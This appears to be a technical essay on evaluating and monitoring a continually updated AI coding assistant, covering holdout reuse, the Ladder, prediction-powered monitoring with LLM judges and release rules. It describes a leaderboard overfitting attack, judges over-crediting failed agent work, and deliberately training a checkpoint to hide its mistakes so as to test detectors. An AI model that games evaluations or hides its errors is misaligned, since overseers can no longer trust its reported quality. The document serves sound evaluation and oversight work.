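A hidden test gradually stops being held out if developers use it to choose checkpoints. A five-hour update cycle produces 100 checkpoints in about three weeks. Suppose all 100 have a true accuracy of 80%, and the developers test each one on the same 1,000 items and keep the highest scorer. Each score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 points. If the errors were independent, the highest score would overstate the checkpoint's true accuracy by about 3.2 points on average.

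The errors are not independent, because all the checkpoints are scored on the same items. If the set happens to be easy, every score is too high by a similar amount, which doesn't favour any checkpoint. Only the items on which checkpoints differ can create a false winner. If each pair of checkpoints differs on 32 of the 1,000 items, their scores correlate at 0.9, and the winner's apparent advantage shrinks to about 1 point.

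Reusing a test set can do more damage when earlier scores influence later submissions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack on machine-learning competition leaderboards. The attacker submits many random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The kept lists agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden answers and 1,000 random lists, a rough calculation gives the combined list a score of 61%, compared with 50% on new questions.

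In the worst case, a developer who keeps every update that scores slightly higher, and trains the next one from it, could accumulate lucky gains in a similar way. But Blum and Hardt also examined a real Kaggle competition, with 1,785 valid submissions and public scores based on 3,600 items, and found little overfitting. They suggest that reusing a held-out set often does little harm because people respond only to clear improvements.

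### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose limiting what developers learn from each test. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, uses two sets of items: one that developers can study freely and one that stays hidden. For each checkpoint, the software does the following:

1. Compute the checkpoint's accuracy on both sets.
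2. Compare the gap between them with a threshold, for example 1 point plus a little random noise.
3. If the gap is smaller, report the accuracy on the open set. The developers learn only that the hidden set roughly agrees.
4. If the gap is larger, report the accuracy on the hidden set with some noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, stop answering until the developers supply new hidden items.

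The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics that reveal very little about any single record. Here, it stops developers from working out the answers to individual items. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with enough hidden items, every accuracy reported before the budget runs out is very likely to be within a chosen tolerance of the true value. The number of checkpoints can grow exponentially with the number of hidden items, as long as few of them overfit the open set.

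For a tolerance of 5 points, a 5% chance of failure, 100 checkpoints and a budget of 10, the theorem requires about 55 million hidden items, far more than most developers have. With 1,000 items, Thresholdout is still a sensible precaution, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the hidden items are drawn independently from a fixed population. If users start to make different requests, the reported accuracy will still describe performance on the old ones.

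A second algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, SparseValidate, is more useful at this scale. It answers only yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this checkpoint's accuracy below 77%?", and stops after a fixed number of yeses. Suppose the developers test 100 checkpoints and stop after two yeses. Only about 5,000 sequences of answers are possible, so the developers can learn very little about the items. If a checkpoint is chosen without the hidden set and its true accuracy is near 80%, the chance that its score on 1,000 items is at least 6 points too high is about one in a million. For the hundredth checkpoint, which may depend on all the earlier answers, the chance is at most 5,000 times higher, or about 0.5%. This holds only if the developers see nothing except the answers, so they need new items once they have read the ones a checkpoint failed.

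### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own mechanism, the Ladder, reports a score only when it clearly beats the previous best:

1. Measure the new checkpoint's error rate on the hidden items.
2. If it is lower than the best so far by more than a fixed step, publish it, rounded to the nearest step, and make it the new best.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

If the step is 1 point and the best error rate so far is 20%, the published figures for checkpoints with error rates of 19.6%, 19.3% and 18.7% would be 20%, 20% and 19%. The first two get the same figure, so the developers cannot learn anything from the small difference between them.

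Another version automatically sets the step to one standard error of the difference between the new checkpoint and the previous best. If the two differ on 32 of 1,000 items, the step is about 0.6 points. Blum and Hardt describe this rule as mainly heuristic because it doesn't correct for repeated testing. Even so, when they attacked it, its bias was no larger than the best of many random lists would show by luck.

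They prove that the fixed-step version's published figure stays close to the true error rate of the best submission so far, even if every submission depends on earlier results. The maximum error grows only with the cube root of log(k)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of items. But the guarantee is weak for small test sets. With 1,000 items and 100 checkpoints, it allows an error of about 33 points even with the best step. Like Dwork and colleagues, they assume the items are independent draws from a fixed population. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. The same should apply to ten teams in one company that each run a Ladder on the same items and share what they learn.

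The Ladder could help developers decide when a checkpoint is good enough to become the new reference, but it cannot reveal a decline. If a checkpoint's error rate rose from 20% to 30%, the published figure would still be 20%. A limited yes-or-no check is better for detecting declines.

### Correcting an automatic judge with fresh labels

The reliable way to avoid overfitting to a test set is to use new items. A coding assistant receives new requests all day, but somebody has to judge its answers. An automatic judge, usually another language model, can grade thousands cheaply, but it makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference uses a few human labels to estimate the judge's average error, then subtracts that error from the judge's average score.

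Suppose the judge grades 1,500 edits and finds 12% of them faulty. Programmers check another 100, chosen at random, and find 20 faulty, while the judge flags 13 of the same 100. The judge's rate is therefore about 7 points too low, and the corrected estimate is 12% + 7% = 19%. If the judge missed 8 of the 20 faulty edits and wrongly flagged one sound edit, the estimate has a standard error of about 3.0 points. The 100 human labels alone would give a standard error of 4.0 points, so using the judge improves precision as much as adding about 70 human labels would.

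Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, turn this into an alarm. They multiply the judge's scores by a weight η, which falls towards zero if the judge's past scores have been uninformative. The procedure is as follows:

1. During a period when the model works well, estimate its error rate and compute an upper confidence limit.
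2. In each later round, collect at least one human label and a larger number of judge scores.
3. Compute the corrected estimate for the round and add it to a running average over all rounds.
4. Compute a lower confidence limit for the running average, using a method that stays valid however often anyone looks.
5. Raise an alarm if the lower limit exceeds the upper limit from step 1 by more than a chosen tolerance.

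The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level chosen in advance, however bad the judge is. This guarantee requires true labels on a random sample in every round. Zhang and colleagues monitor a fixed model whose inputs change, but the argument should carry over to a changing model if each checkpoint is fixed before its labels are drawn. The approach builds on the method in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), which is designed to detect only shifts that make performance worse.

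In Zhang and colleagues' language-model test, the questions became harder after step 200, and the running error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. With one human label and 15 judge scores per step, the alarm came at about step 500, compared with step 530 using human labels alone. Better judges gave earlier alarms, on average at step 509 with the weakest judge and step 450 with GPT-4.1. The improvement was modest, and the alarm still came long after the error rate passed the permitted level, even though they allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm.

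Much of the delay comes from the running average, in which earlier good results offset a recent decline. *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the statistics library glide, illustrates this with simulated data. A chatbot's hallucination rate starts at 28%, below a limit of 30%, and begins to climb after week 15. With 20 human labels a week, the alarm comes in week 38, when the true weekly rate has reached about 55%. Running a new test every week is faster, but in a simulation without drift it raised four false alarms in 50 weeks, while the monitor raised none. Developers could restart the average at each new reference checkpoint, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

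The judge may become less accurate as the assistant changes. Suppose an update makes the code look tidier, and the judge now flags only 6% of edits, although 20% are still faulty. Programmers who check 100 new edits will find about 20 faults where the judge finds about 6, so the correction grows to 14 points and the estimate stays near 20%. If the developers kept using the old 7-point correction, they would get 13% and wrongly conclude that the code had improved. Fresh labels in every round avoid this bias, though problems take longer to detect when the judge is less accurate.

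Judges tend to err by passing failed work. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, found that a generic judge passed 17.3% of an agent's failed attempts on customer-service tasks. A rubric developed from attempts with known outcomes reduced this to 11.5%, but the difference was only three attempts. No such method can correct errors that the human labellers also make, so if programmers with ten minutes per edit miss a fault, the corrected estimate will omit it too.

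### Evaluations that expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that safety testing depends on freezing a model before evaluating it. Developers normally release the same frozen model they evaluated, so the evaluation describes the model that people use. A model that learns continually from its users changes after release, so the evaluation describes only an earlier version. One of the paper's examples is a coding assistant that refuses some security requests. Users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so training on their satisfaction gradually makes the assistant refuse less, even without an attack.

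According to the post, frontier models do not yet learn this way at scale. Cursor's practice lies between this kind of learning and a fixed model, since each checkpoint stays fixed until the next replaces it. Evaluators can therefore name the exact checkpoint they tested. But if an evaluation takes a week, about 33 newer checkpoints will have appeared by the end.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests four responses and says that none is fully developed. The most practical now is update logging, in which developers store every checkpoint with its training data, reward function and test results. They can then return to an earlier version and find out when a fault first appeared, although the log won't show what the model learned from the data.

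Drift bounds would require a model to stay within some distance of its evaluated state, and would trigger a new evaluation if it moved further. Developers can already do this by measuring KL divergence from a fixed reference. Drift bounds are useful for deciding when to test again, but they give little protection against rare, destructive behaviour.

Continuous certification would replace one-time approval with permanent monitoring, including real-time access for regulators. Prediction-powered monitoring makes this feasible for common faults that people can label. Continuous monitoring is much harder for dangerous capabilities, which experts test through long, careful probing. For those, a more realistic option is a certificate that expires after a fixed time or a fixed amount of drift, whichever comes first.

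The remaining proposal, compartmentalisation, would separate the parts of a model that learn from the parts that keep it safe. Freezing some of the weights is easy, but the model's behaviour can still change. In Paula and colleagues' experiment, Gemma lost accuracy even though its original weights stayed the same.

The post also warns that continuous evaluation can become part of what the model learns from. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping test prompts, and the model's answers to them, out of the feedback data. They also need to keep part of the evaluation fixed so that they can compare results over time. *General Machine Learning Theory for Learning Under Variable Regimes* (Osmani, 2026) includes a "protected evaluative core" in its definition of learning under changing conditions, but does not claim to be a complete quantitative theory. The core could be a small set of anchor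 items that developers keep alongside the new ones and rarely use.

### Failures that no single output shows

Scoring outputs one at a time misses some failures, even if the judge is accurate and sees every output. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a study by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the diversity of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Suppose 1,000 users ask a chatbot for a business idea and all receive the same one. A judge might rate each reply 8 out of 10, the same average score that 1,000 different ideas would have received. Only comparing the replies with each other would reveal the repetition.

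Bajaj calls a measurement blind to a failure if its values look normal while the failure is happening and no other signal reveals it. The blindness is incidental if the available data would reveal the failure but nobody has set up the right measurement. It is structural if no calculation on the available data could reveal it. In the example of updates A and B, the blindness is structural if developers record only the kept-edit rate. If they also store the edits, it is incidental, because they could run hidden tests on the stored edits.

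Bajaj classifies 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent, meaning they were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. This figure is not a good estimate of how common silent failures are, because public records leave out failures that nobody discovered and some of Bajaj's categories count as silent by definition. The distinction between the two types of blindness is more useful, because it shows whether developers need a new calculation or new data.

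An evaluation is also worth testing on a model with a known fault. The developers of the coding assistant could train a checkpoint to ask needless questions or hide its mistakes, then run it through the usual tests. If it passes, the tests do not detect that fault.

### Testing what an output still tells a user

Average quality can also hide a change in what a model's outputs are evidence of. For example, a needless clarifying question may be polite, relevant and well written. To find out what such a question signals, developers have to compare the model's outputs with the states that users infer from them.

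| Output | What a user infers | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | The request is ambiguous | Share of questions that follow ambiguous requests |
| Edit without a warning | The edit is sound | Share of these edits that pass hidden tests |
| Praise for a business plan | The plan is sound | Share of praised plans that independent judges consider sound |
| "I am 80% sure" | The answer has an 80% chance of being right | Share of these answers that are right |
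| Legal citation | A relevant case exists | Share of citations that a lawyer can find and considers relevant |

For the first row, the developers could take 200 recent clarifying questions and have people judge whether each request was ambiguous. This would estimate the share of ambiguous requests to within about 6 percentage points. They also need to run the old checkpoint on the same requests, because a change in users can hide a change in the model.

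For example, the early checkpoint asked a question in response to 80% of ambiguous requests and 5% of clear ones. When 20% of requests were ambiguous, 80% of its questions followed an ambiguous request. Suppose a new checkpoint asks a question in response to 70% of ambiguous requests and 20% of clear ones, and 40% of requests are now ambiguous. Then 70% of its questions follow an ambiguous request, which looks like a small decline. But the early checkpoint's share would be 91% on the new mix of requests, and the new checkpoint's share would be only 47% on the old mix.

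If a decline is unavoidable, the developers can restore some of the lost information by telling users that the assistant now also asks questions when a request is difficult for it.

### Release, hold or roll back

Before the first update, the developers should write down the largest loss they will accept on each held-out measure, and who can stop a release. These losses should be relative to a fixed reference checkpoint, so that small ones cannot add up unnoticed. The developers can then choose between three actions:

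- **Release** the checkpoint if the tests rule out a loss larger than the permitted one and its outputs still carry the information that users rely on. It should go to a small share of users first.
- **Hold** it if the results are too uncertain, if the proxy and a held-out measure diverge, or if the output distribution has moved a long way without an explanation. The current checkpoint stays in use while people label more outputs.
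- **Roll back** if a checkpoint already in use fails a held-out test, or if delayed outcomes reveal serious harm. The developers should return to the last checkpoint that passed a full evaluation, which may not be the previous one.

To release a checkpoint, developers must show that any loss is below a set limit, which is stricter than finding no significant decline. Suppose the new checkpoint and the reference solve equally many tasks but differ on 9% of them. With 1,000 tasks, the developers can be 95% confident that the true loss is below about 1.6 points, so they can release the checkpoint if the limit is 2 points. With 100 tasks, they can only rule out a loss above 4.9 points, so they should hold the checkpoint back. If they instead released every checkpoint that showed no significant decline, a smaller test would let more bad checkpoints through.

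Human judgement should also be able to hold a release, as it failed to do before the GPT-4o update.

Not every check can run every five hours, but hidden tests and comparisons with the reference can run on each checkpoint. People could label a sample of outputs every day, covering about five checkpoints, and do a full evaluation whenever the developers want a new reference. If even the automatic checks cannot keep up, the developers should release less often.

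After a rollback, developers have to correct the reward before training resumes, or the next updates will probably cause the same fault. They should also set aside feedback collected from the faulty checkpoint until they know whether it would reinforce the fault.

Because the release tests also become less reliable with use, the developers need one more set of items that never influences an individual release. They might use it once a month to check the other tests. If scores on the release tests have held steady while scores on this set have fallen, the release tests need replacing.
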